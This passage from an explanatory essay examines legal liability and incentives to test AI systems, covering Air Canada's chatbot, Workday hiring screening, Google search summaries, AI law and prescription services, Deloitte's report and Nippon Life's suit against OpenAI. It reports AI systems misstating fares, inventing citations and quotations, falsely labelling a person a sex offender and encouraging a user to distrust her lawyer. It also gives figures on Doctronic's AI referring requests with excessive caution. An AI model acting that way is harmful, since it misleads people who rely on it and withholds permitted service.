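Developers have a stronger reason to worry about copyright because authors and publishers mostly sue them directly. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over about 480,000 books. The case concerned copies that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, and the settlement left open claims about output.

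The $1.5 billion is therefore a poor estimate of what a customer might owe for copied text. At $3,000 a work, a customer that copied ten works would owe $30,000, which could be less than its legal fees. The settlement shows that a modest sum per work can become a very large total for a company that copies on a large scale. A developer that could owe that much has reason to invest in filters whether or not it indemnifies anyone.

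An AI developer also has a selfish reason to defend its customers. If a small customer defended itself badly and lost, the ruling could help copyright owners sue the developer, which may cost the developer much more than paying for a good defence. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep control of the defence when they indemnify a customer, including the choice of lawyers.

### Why other harms get no such promise

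Copying is easier to detect than most other harms because software can compare output with existing text. Software can't check for false statements in the same way because no database lists every true one. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer at certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false claims about him. Blocking a name prevents true statements about the person as well as false ones.

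Discrimination is even harder to detect, because a single rejected job application rarely reveals it. If a hiring agent accepts 25% of one group and 20% of another, a tester needs about 1,100 applicants from each group to detect the difference reliably. Even then, the difference might have a lawful explanation.

Filters can't fully explain these indemnities, because Microsoft covers images without requiring a copying filter for them, and Anthropic's promise doesn't depend on filters. Who controls the risk seems to matter more. The developer chooses the training data, which the customer never sees, while the customer decides how to use the output. This division of control would also explain why all four companies exclude trademark claims, which depend heavily on how the customer uses a name or logo in trade.

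The size of the possible loss also partly explains which risks providers cover. Microsoft says its online services aren't designed for uses where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. A customer that uses them that way must indemnify Microsoft, without a cap, even against claims that Microsoft was negligent. But Google and Anthropic cover the risk of a court ruling against a model's training data, even though such a ruling could expose thousands of customers at once.

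These explanations are weak for some unauthorised acts. Checking refunds against purchase dates, for example, is easier than recognising a disguised copy of a novel. A provider could build that check, require the shop to leave it on, and promise to repay any refund it wrongly lets through. The shop's refund limit would also cap the loss in each case. This promise would go further than Mayer Brown's proposed indemnity, which wouldn't cover the shop's own loss.

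## Claims by people outside the contract: Air Canada and Workday

A contract binds only the people and companies that agree to it. If the headphone shop's agent leaks a customer's home address, the customer can sue the shop, and perhaps the provider too, whatever those two companies have agreed about liability. Their contract matters afterwards, when whichever company paid the customer tries to get the money back from the other. A provider that disclaims responsibility for output is protected against claims by the shop, but not against claims by the customer.

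The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), writes that agreements between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". Such agreements don't bind other websites either. In March 2026, a federal court provisionally blocked a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company. The agent logged in to people's Amazon accounts to shop for them at their request, but Amazon had never authorised it. The dispute then went to a federal appeals court.

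### A chatbot's promise of a cheaper fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling.

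Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for two one-way flights. They applied for the difference on 17 November and were still asking for it in February. An employee then conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt says they didn't accept.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot simply part of the airline's website.

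The airline's other arguments also failed. It said the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones.

The legal ground was *negligent misrepresentation*. A company commits this when it owes someone a duty of care, carelessly tells them something false, and they lose money by reasonably relying on it. Because the standard is reasonable care, evidence of thorough testing could in principle defeat such a claim. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the ruling doesn't establish how much testing would have been enough. But Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, which suggests that test records might not have helped much.

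Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. The tribunal's line items for damages add up to C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. The ruling is well known but carries limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today acknowledges, it isn't a court decision.

### The incentive from an C$812 award

If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and all of them had claimed, Air Canada would have owed about C$812,000. A C$200,000 testing programme that halved the number of misled passengers would then have saved it about C$406,000. But Moffatt needed a screenshot, months of emails and a case that ended 15 months after the flights. If only one passenger in 50 had gone that far, the airline would have owed about C$16,000, and the same testing would have saved it about C$8,000.

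The error may even have brought in revenue, since Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay the full fare. An award of this size gives a company reason to correct an error it already knows about, because rewriting one sentence costs almost nothing, but very little reason to search for unknown ones. The bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the C$812.

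Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, was liable for the whole award. The decision doesn't name any outside supplier of the chatbot. Any such supplier would have lost money only if its contract required it to repay Air Canada or if the airline stopped buying from it.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Workday sells personnel software by subscription, including tools that screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the individual employers.

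Suing Workday was difficult because the federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so Workday could be liable if employers had given it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

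Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet maker. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, but the maker would have played no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools, however, allegedly took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

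She also described how, without this rule, a vendor could secretly build a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers could use it without knowing. Nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers didn't intend to discriminate and the law wouldn't cover the vendor that did.

Workday could be an agent because of the work it allegedly took over, not because of how it charges, which is by subscription. A provider that sells finished work, such as a shortlist of candidates, would find it even harder to argue that it supplied only a tool. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it found candidates for employers. A provider that did find candidates, and charged for each hire, might count as an employment agency as well as an agent.

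But this theory depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination laws. A customer who loses money through an AI support agent's mistake can't use those laws against the provider and would need another ground, such as negligence. Other outsiders are suing on other grounds. Nippon Life, for instance, is suing OpenAI over legal work that ChatGPT did for someone else.

### What the court has decided so far

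Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarizes the rulings in the litigation up to the end of 2025. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains the March 2026 order. The law firm Duane Morris covers the next two orders, the first of them in Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Mobley's first complaint fails, but he may rewrite it |
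| July 2024 | Workday may be liable as the employers' agent; claims of deliberate discrimination fail |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join the age claim, for now |
| July 2025 | The age claim includes HiredScore, screening software that Workday bought in 2024 |
| March 2026 | Job applicants can challenge hiring practices that put older people at a disadvantage, even unintentionally |
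| May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias tests |
| June 2026 | Applicants outside California may sue Workday under California law |

According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin also held in the June order that Workday answers directly under California law for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers are liable. A contract that made employers responsible for every hiring decision therefore wouldn't protect Workday from these claims.

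No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Lin had to assume in 2024 that Mobley's allegations were true, and the parties still dispute whether employers delegated their decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's latest filings, from 10 November, in which Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the challenged decisions and asks Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

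More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored applications from most of them. It adds that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison doesn't show whether equally qualified applicants had different chances, because rejection and silence are the usual results of applying for a job.

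The March hearing matters a great deal for the incentive to test because grouping claims raises *d*, the chance that someone traces a harm to the provider. If people had to sue separately, few would hire a lawyer over $1,000, and most couldn't tell whether the software had scored them. If 15,000 people each received $1,000 in a grouped case, Workday would owe $15 million. The possible total is far larger. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings that count about 1.1 billion rejections through Workday's software.

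The evidence is also hard to collect. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the court ruled Workday didn't have to hand over applicants' data because its contract says that employers own it. When the applicants asked third parties for data, some told them to get it from Workday.

### Bias tests that only lawyers may see

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The applicants asked for the results, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects them. As Maatman and colleagues explain, Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the purpose of the tests was to get legal advice, and the company hadn't given the data to a regulator. Beeler also held that Workday didn't waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

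The ruling makes it safer for a company to look for bias by letting it keep some test results secret. A company that expects its opponents to read every test may prefer not to run any. But tests meant to improve the product may not qualify for the privilege. A company that wants to keep the privilege has to limit who sees the results, which could exclude the engineers who would fix the tool. It would also generally lose the privilege by showing the results to customers, so a vendor that fears lawsuits has a reason to hide its tests from the employers who most need to see them.

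Beeler did order Workday to produce reports about its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so the reports might show whether it knew about differences between groups.

### Google's search summaries and California's AB 316

An AI system can harm people who have never used it. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because its AI search summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Google couldn't argue that he should have checked the summary, because he wasn't the one relying on it.

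In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to *AI and Liability* by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026). Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling goes further than *Moffatt*, where the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. Google's summaries rewrite what other people have published, and the court still treated them as Google's own words.

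Google built the model and runs the search engine, so it has no outside provider to blame or to ask for repayment. Schneier estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because not every search produces a summary. Most of the errors are also harmless, but even a tiny share of harmful ones would mean many possible claims. If the ruling stands, Google would therefore have good reason to test searches for people's names especially carefully.

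A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's "separate entity" argument about its chatbot would very probably fail there.

Under AB 316, though, the victim still has to prove a claim such as negligence. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another company was partly or wholly at fault. If the headphone shop's agent misstates the refund deadline, the shop can blame the provider for changing the model, and the provider can blame the shop for uploading an old policy.

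Testing therefore still matters under AB 316, but it can help either side. Good records help a company defend itself, as they would help the invoice agent's provider. If a test exposed the fault, however, the company would find it very hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable, particularly if it released the agent anyway. Where strict product liability applies, the court would not need to decide whether the company had taken enough care.

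### Can software be a legal agent?

In *Mobley*, the alleged agent is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, says the software itself can't be a legal agent. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews a forthcoming article in which DeMott calls AI agents instruments that a developer creates and a user deploys. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who consent to it, and the agent must answer for losses it causes, but software can't consent and has no money to pay for those losses.

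DeMott would still borrow one idea from agency law. Under *apparent authority*, a company is bound by what its representative does if the company led outsiders to believe that the representative was allowed to do it. Outsiders can't know what instructions an AI agent received, so this rule would stop the company from relying on undisclosed limits on the agent. Mik doubts that the idea is needed, because a company is already responsible for its tools. She also doubts that it fits, because someone talking to a shop's chatbot may not think of the bot and the shop as two parties.

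Schneier argues the opposite, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A business that would be liable for a human writer's mistake shouldn't escape liability by replacing the writer with software. Despite this disagreement, DeMott and Schneier would both hold the deployer responsible for most of the same errors.

Whether courts treat an AI agent as an employee or a tool could still affect how much testing protects the deployer from liability. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if it trained the employee well. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, testing would prevent some claims but provide no defence to the rest. If they treated the agent as a tool, the victim would often have to prove that the deployer chose, tested or supervised it carelessly, so good test records could defeat the claim.

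The law often assumes that a principal knows whatever its agent knows. If an AI were treated as a full agent, a company could also be responsible for knowing every relevant fact its AI had processed, including facts no employee had seen. DeMott thinks this could simplify litigation, but Mik urges caution because it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows".

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) goes much further and proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every official action would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the human owners. This should help when dozens of agents from several providers work on one task and nobody can tell which agent caused the harm.

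They also claim, more controversially, that holding humans liable won't be enough, because an agent may do something harmful without telling anyone, and its owner can't deter harm they don't know about. An AI that runs an A-corp would need the company's money and computing power to pursue its own goals. Paying damages would reduce these resources, so the AI would have reason to take care and to check the agents it delegates to.

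This requires an AI with stable goals that responds to the threat of losing resources, but the real models in Su's experiments showed no detectable response to rewards described in a prompt. An A-corp with few assets would also have little to lose, like any provider that cannot pay. Arbel and colleagues would let victims pursue the human owners when those owners could reasonably have prevented the harm, so how well the owners tested the AI would matter again.

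### Who pays in the end

Suppose the headphone shop's agent wrongly promises a $200 discount to each of 400 customers who have already bought their headphones. A court orders the shop to honour the promises, which costs it $80,000 plus $20,000 in legal fees. The shop pays its provider $60,000 a year.

| Contract between shop and provider | Provider repays | Shop bears |
|---|---|---|
| Provider disclaims all output | $0 | $100,000 |
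| Provider warrants accurate answers, capped at twelve months' fees | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Provider indemnifies the shop against customers' claims, without a cap | $100,000 | $0 |
| Provider disclaims output, and the shop must indemnify the provider | $0 | $100,000, plus the provider's costs if customers sue it too |

The last row resembles the apparent effect of Intercom's standard terms. The shop could then end up paying even if a lawsuit against the provider succeeded. If the shop went bankrupt, the provider would have to pay.

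If the contract doesn't assign a loss, the company that paid it may have to bear all of it. In many places, a company that has paid for a shared wrong can seek a contribution from the other wrongdoer. But in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court found no such right under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Without an indemnity in its contract, an employer that loses a Title VII case over a vendor's screening tool may therefore be unable to recover the loss from the vendor.

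A shop that expects to bear these losses has some reason to test. If it estimates a 5% chance each year of the $100,000 loss, its expected loss is $5,000 a year. Asking the agent 200 questions about discounts and checking the answers might cost $1,000, which is worthwhile if it removes at least a fifth of the risk. If the provider keeps changing the model and the shop repeats the test every three months, testing costs $4,000 a year and would have to remove at least four-fifths of the risk.

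The provider could do much of this work more cheaply. If 8,000 shops each spent $4,000 a year, the total would be $32 million, mostly for checking the same underlying agent. The provider could test how the agent handles discounts once for everyone and leave each shop to check its own policy. But under a disclaimer, the provider has no direct financial reason to run those tests unless customers demand them.

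A large retailer might get test results or a better indemnity by threatening to switch providers. A small shop probably can't, and switching helps only if it can tell which provider's agent makes fewer mistakes. That is hard when contracts like Intercom's forbid customers from publishing what they find.

Employers have more at stake, so they have more reason to ask. A lawyer quoted by Sellers says the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. She or he advises employers to vet even vendors that advertise their tools as free of bias. A general certificate may not be enough, because Stanford University research reported by Sellers found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some applicants.

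Employers can also leave a risky feature switched off. Nearly 500 of the employers in the Workday applicants' declarations hadn't enabled any of the challenged features, though fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason. Bussing recommends that employers that do use AI screening monitor who gets hired from each protected group, with a lawyer's help if they're worried about what they might find. An employer can do this without the vendor's permission because it owns the applicant data, but it would probably need the vendor's help to find out why the software scored one group lower.

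## AI in licensed and professional work

The headphone shop can check a refund against the purchase date, even if few shops do. A patient usually can't tell whether a prescription is right, and a client can't tell whether a solicitor has missed a better argument. Both rely on someone who knows more than they do, and the law holds that person to a higher standard than a software vendor.

### What a professional owes

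The *professional standard of care* is the skill and care that a competent member of the profession would have used. In the leading English case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), courts can reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis.

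A professional who meets this standard owes nothing for a bad result. A solicitor can prepare a case well and still lose it, but one who misses the filing deadline may have to pay the client what the claim was worth. It's unclear what a provider would have to prove with its test records to meet the standard, because no accepted practice exists yet for an AI that drafts claims or renews prescriptions. If a court compared the AI with a competent human, the provider could be liable for a mistake that no solicitor would make, even if its agent made half as many mistakes as a solicitor overall.

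Unlike vendors, professionals usually can't disclaim this duty. Most American states forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer advises the client. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient gave up the right to sue for negligence.

English solicitors may not cap their liability below the insurance they must carry, which is £3 million per claim for a company. Suppose a firm charges £500 and misses the deadline on a client's £200,000 claim. A cap of twelve months' fees would limit the firm's liability to £500. Under the solicitors' rules, it owes the whole £200,000, so *s*, its share of the loss, is 1 instead of 0.0025.

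Compulsory insurance enables a small firm to pay such a claim. The insurer bears most of the loss, while the firm pays an excess and perhaps a higher premium. Some professional policies elsewhere now exclude AI, but the English regulator's minimum terms restrict what a solicitor's insurer can exclude.

Licensing can make a firm test before anyone has been hurt. If a licence is worth £1 million to a firm and the regulator will grant it only after tests that cost £200,000, the firm will run them even if no client would discover an error. But a firm may test only what the regulator asks about.

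### Garfield, a law firm that may not cite cases

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm permitted to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Garfield helps businesses claim unpaid bills of up to £10,000 each through the small claims court, and Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that other law firms can offer it under their own names.

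Approval took eight months, and Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, told the Law Gazette that the regulator "put me through a grilling". The SRA wanted assurance that Garfield had ways to check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Under limits set by the SRA, the system can't propose case law or take any step without the client's approval. Garfield's website says it won't advise on the merits of a case, as The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports.

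The ban on case law was well timed. In June 2025, the High Court warned lawyers about AI after 18 of the 45 cases cited in a claim for about £89 million didn't exist. A system that can't propose cases doesn't need to be tested for inventing them, though Garfield still has to show that the restriction works. Young told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that Garfield combines a language model with a rule-based expert system. The rules should also make testing easier, since a rule for calculating a deadline gives the same answer every time.

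The client's approval is a check on the facts. A plumber owed £4,000 can see whether a letter names the right customer and the right sum, but probably not whether it relies on the right court rule. Unlike human review under some outsourcing contracts, the client's approval doesn't release the firm from responsibility. Named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's output and for anything that goes wrong.

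The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. He is also the chief executive, so the person responsible for professional standards benefits when supervision costs less. Young told the Financial Times at the launch that he would check every output at first and move to checking samples as the firm grew. He has a strong personal reason to check properly because a tribunal can end a solicitor's career, and this gives his sign-off more weight than that of a clerk who has two minutes for each invoice.

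Solicitors Journal's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* mentions monitoring and supervision during the launch phase and the mandatory insurance. Liability probably matters to Garfield too, since its cheapest letters cost about £2 at launch and one lost £10,000 debt would equal the fees from 5,000 such letters. But the SRA asked its questions before Garfield had any clients who could sue, so the licence is the clearest reason for the early checks.

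The SRA has since authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, and told the International Bar Association that it did so "in the same way we authorise any law firm". Neither approval came with a published error rate, so prospective clients cannot tell from them how often the systems make mistakes.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has published much more about Doctronic, a health company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. State law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for a limited trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Doctronic "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". Doctronic currently charges no renewal fee, so it has no fee to lose if it gets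 a renewal wrong.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new one, change the dose or handle controlled substances. The approved list of about 190 drugs still includes some that need care, such as the blood thinner apixaban. Stopping apixaban too early raises the risk of a stroke, so wrongly refusing a renewal can also do harm.

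The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | the first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
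| Two | the next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the signed agreement, which is the better authority. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports 250 renewals for each category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two.

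In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal. In phase two, the patient may already have the pills when the physician objects. By phase three, review is mainly useful for finding recurring faults. If a fault affects ten patients in a month, a 10% random sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of those patients, and a 5% sample has about a 40% chance.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with its AI but doesn't set a minimum rate. The state did better in a later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. That one requires a rate above 98% and later above 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

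### What the first results show

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one physician had judged 97% of all the recommended renewals appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

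For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would approve about 22. Doctronic told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year. At 20,000 requests, the AI would recommend more than 400 renewals that neither physician would approve. Most would probably do little harm, since Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

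Doctronic often cites a higher figure, 99.2% agreement with physicians, from a study its two founders helped write. The study compared treatment plans, not renewals, in 500 urgent-care consultations, and the top diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. The 91% figure is more relevant, although Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is weak evidence about the AI alone, since a physician was approving every prescription. Even 250 unsupervised renewals without a serious error would show only that the serious-error rate was probably below 1.2%. Outside testers had also found ways to misuse the system, though the state thought safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

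Physicians questioned roughly one in eleven recommendations, so they evidently did more than click "approve". But Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, after the findings that the system was too cautious, the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did, the published figures would describe an older version, and Doctronic would need new ones before physicians stopped checking every case.

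### The physicians' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme, which the board had learned of only after launch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that a prescription renewal is a chance to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the medicine still works, and that a patient who skips this may stay on a poor treatment for years.

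The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a physician was still approving every renewal and several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but it doesn't defend phase three, the board's main worry. In July, Doctronic told ABC News that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

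The American College of Physicians (2026) made the strongest criticism of the evidence, telling the board that agreement between an AI and a physician doesn't by itself establish that the AI is safe. Both may overlook the same problem, particularly if the physician sees only what the AI has collected. For example, David Nau, a pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics (*Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions*, 2026) that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can.

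A better test would give some patients a full examination after the AI decides, then count the problems that both the AI and the reviewing physician missed. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence of this kind before physicians stop approving each renewal. It also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which could make even phase one less reliable as physicians get used to the system.

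### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the state promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the clinician doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. Nau says a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone. Listing a physician then gives patients someone to sue but little protection against mistakes, because the physician may never have seen the case.

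According to Nau, Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, because courts have rarely been asked to decide.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the programme carries malpractice insurance, and the company told Nolan that the policy holds its AI to the same legal standard as a doctor. The state agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources, but it doesn't require malpractice insurance or set a minimum level of cover. Doctronic could therefore keep its permission if an insurer refused to renew the policy, whereas an English law firm that can't get insurance has to close.

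Doctronic's terms of service describe the Utah service as "physician-authorized." Unless the customer opts out, they also require individual arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions. A patient who suffers a stroke may still bring a claim alone, but hundreds of patients who each lost a day's work to a bad renewal probably won't. Doctronic therefore faces less legal risk from small, common errors.

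The state's supervision has led to more visible changes than the threat of lawsuits. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug from the approved list. Doctronic also has a commercial reason to cooperate, because it wants to add medicines and has talked to regulators in Arizona. By October 2026, Utah's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

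### Deloitte's missing references

Management consultants don't need a licence, so nobody had to approve Deloitte's methods before it wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits, and published it in 2025.

Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a Deloitte report cited a book his colleague had never written. The report also cited other works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127 and disclosed the use of GPT-4o. Deloitte didn't publicly say that the model had caused the errors, but such errors are typical of it.

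Deloitte gave up the last instalment of its fee, reportedly about A$98,000, or 22% of the total. Checking 141 references at 15 minutes each would have taken about 35 hours and, at A$300 an hour, cost roughly A$10,600. The check would be worth paying for if it lowered the chance of a refund by at least 11 percentage points.

Deloitte may well have thought the chance was lower. Clients rarely look up footnotes, and Rudge could check them only because the department had published the report. The refund also bore no clear relation to the harm. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed, but a reader who relied on the invented quotation in a legal dispute could have lost much more than A$98,000.

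Senior people at Deloitte were responsible for the report and officials accepted it, but evidently nobody on either side had opened all the references. Their sign-off therefore mostly determined who would be embarrassed if the report contained errors. The bad publicity worldwide probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did. It gives consultants a good reason to check references in work that will become public, but much less reason to check them in a confidential report.

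Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada. In November 2025, journalists found false citations in a health workforce plan that had cost the province of Newfoundland and Labrador almost C$1.6 million. Deloitte had delivered the plan before the Australian scandal, so the case shows that the missing check wasn't confined to one office, not that Deloitte failed to learn from the scandal.

Australia's November 2025 plan for AI in the public service makes outside providers responsible for the quality of work they do with AI, and the government's model clauses let agencies require contractors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure alone might not have prevented these errors, since Deloitte ran GPT-4o on the department's own system. A clause requiring the contractor to confirm that a person has opened every source would address the problem more directly. An agency could test that confirmation by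 looking up ten references at random. If 14 of the 141 references were fake, the agency would have a 66% chance of finding at least one.

### When the AI has no licence

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a dispute with Nippon over disability benefits. According to the complaint, she later showed ChatGPT a message from her lawyer, and its reply encouraged her suspicion that the lawyer had misled her. She dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare dozens of court filings to try to reopen the case.

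Nippon also accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and abusing the legal process. It wants $300,000 in compensation, mainly for the cost of responding to the filings, and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

The standard of care doesn't help Nippon much, even if a court applies it to ChatGPT. A lawyer owes that care to the client and usually not to the opponent, so Dela Torre would have the more natural malpractice claim. But unlike Nippon, she accepted OpenAI's terms, which disclaim the accuracy of its output. Nippon therefore has to rely on claims that a non-client can bring. It also has to persuade the court that a chatbot's answers amount to legal practice even though the user decides what to file.

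The punitive damages would affect OpenAI's incentives most. A total of $10.3 million is about 34 times the alleged loss. In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, that would be the right deterrent if only one in 34 such harms led to a payment. The true share may be even smaller, because an opponent in court rarely knows who or what drafted the papers.

OpenAI tested its models on legal work long before the lawsuit. In March 2023, it reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring in about the top tenth of test takers, though later research put the ranking lower. No licensing authority had required the test, and the result was excellent publicity. But because the exam measures legal knowledge, it couldn't show whether a model would tell an angry client that the case is over.

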